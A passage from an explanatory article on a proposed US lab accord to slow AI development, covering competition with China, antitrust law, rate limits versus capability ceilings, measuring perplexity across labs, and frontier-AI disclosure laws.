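The accord's auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but those procedures may be weak, and even good ones can let a dangerous model through. Anthropic's policy already provides for a similar outside review about once a year, and that review explicitly excludes whether the results were safe. Altman hopes the accord will lead to further steps. According to Mowshowitz, he argues that discussing perplexity would help the companies keep their promise under the accord to establish safety standards.

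### Would China simply overtake?

American labs and politicians fear that a slowdown in the United States would let China take the lead in AI. An agreement among six American companies does not bind Chinese companies such as DeepSeek or Moonshot.

How long American labs can slow down without losing their lead depends on how large it is. Suppose they are seven months ahead, which is Epoch AI's average, and halve their pace while Chinese labs continue as before. The gap then shrinks by half a month every month, so the Chinese labs catch up after 14 months. With Epoch AI's lowest and highest figures for the gap, four and 14 months, catching up takes eight and 28 months. If the American labs stop completely, it takes four to 14 months. These estimates are somewhat too short, because Chinese labs learn from American models and papers and would have less to learn from during a slowdown.

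A short or moderate slowdown therefore does not require an agreement with China, but a long one does. The employees' letter accounts for this by asking for an international framework. Whether China would accept one and whether inspectors could verify compliance are separate questions. A slowdown of a few months could still give evaluators testing windows several times as long as those labs have recently disclosed.

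### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to produce less or to improve their products more slowly, and a concern for safety is not a general excuse. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A pause for safety is meant to protect the public, whereas the diesel agreement harmed it, but both involve competitors deciding together how far to develop a technology.

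There are also practical reasons for the legal worry. A secret or excessive slowdown would leave customers with higher prices and worse products, and a few large companies could use common standards to keep out smaller ones. In its reply to the safety index, Mistral objected to a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

Labs can avoid most of the legal risk if a government sets the limit. American law generally protects companies that jointly ask for regulation, even if the regulation would benefit them, and a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its rivals. The employees' letter therefore carries less legal risk than a private agreement about perplexity. Labs can also share information about dangers, or give evaluators access, without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. Signing the accord at the White House does not by itself change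 competition law, so companies that wanted to go further than the accord would probably ask for a formal exemption first.

### Who gains from a limit?

The people who propose these limits run the companies that would be subject to them. Quartz suggested that Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI also "reads as a positioning statement". Warnings that a product is extremely powerful can help sell it, and a leading company might want a rule that stops others from catching up.

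A limit's design affects who gains. Suppose one lab is at 170 on a capability scale and another is at 160. If a rule allows everyone at most five points a year, the first lab keeps its ten-point lead while the rule lasts. If nobody may go above 175, the leader has to stop first and the follower can catch up. A limit on the rate of progress, like the one Amodei suggests, is therefore better for the leader than a fixed ceiling like Pachocki's. Outsiders can use this difference to see which proposals would put their proposers at a disadvantage, though it doesn't show anyone's motives.

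Some of the proposals have already put their supporters at a disadvantage. When OpenAI published its scores, it gave competitors a clearer picture of its pre-training, and it said it had hesitated for that reason. The 1,200 employees presumably include many whose shares would be worth less after a long slowdown. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, but the same interests will remain when a limit starts to cost money, which is the harder problem. About 40 percent of the stock market's value is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios, so investors and politicians would also press for an exception.

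### A ceiling that every lab measures differently

A common limit needs a measure that is comparable across labs. Log-perplexity is not yet comparable, because it is an average per token and labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two labs' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If the first lab divides the passage into 250 tokens, its model scores 200/250, or 0.80. If the second lab divides it into 200 longer tokens, its model scores 1.00. Because a higher score indicates worse prediction, the second lab would appear to be far below the limit, although its model is just as good.

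Dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves this problem, since both models then score 0.20. Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI uses its own internal code, which it can't share with rivals, and a lab whose training data happened to resemble the test would get a better score. The range in which Pachocki expects new capabilities is only 0.02 wide, so a small distortion could put a model on the wrong side of a limit. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges the difficulty but thinks labs could find comparable measures if they agreed to be transparent. For example, an independent evaluator could keep a secret collection of new text and run every lab's base model on it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that, for now, other labs' scores are not public.

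Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable. Because OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a limit slightly better than GPT-4's score would have allowed almost three years of progress. If labs faced such a limit today, they could keep improving their models by moving chips from pre-training to post-training. Pachocki recognises this, so he wants "other measurements" too, but the labs could also disagree about each additional measure.

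A limit on computing power would be easier to check from outside, because chips and data centres are hard to hide. But labs need less and less computing power to reach the same capability. For this reason, a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, considered perplexity a much better basis for a limit than compute, according to Mowshowitz. Evaluators could use compute to identify which models need attention, then test those models to decide whether development may continue.

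### What the law already requires

Governments have so far mostly written the labs' own practices into law as disclosure requirements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they deploy a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, including how far they involved outside evaluators. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any such assessments of models they use internally. The law does not require an independent audit. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge.

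New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on testing. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce the risks they find. The voluntary Code of Practice also calls for independent outside evaluations, with some exceptions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties. Its separate Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, which can go beyond what the law requires.

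None of these three laws sets a minimum number of days for testing. The European code's guideline of 20 business days comes closest, but a developer may try to show that it complies with the AI Act in another way. In California, a lab can publish its assessment on the day it releases the model.
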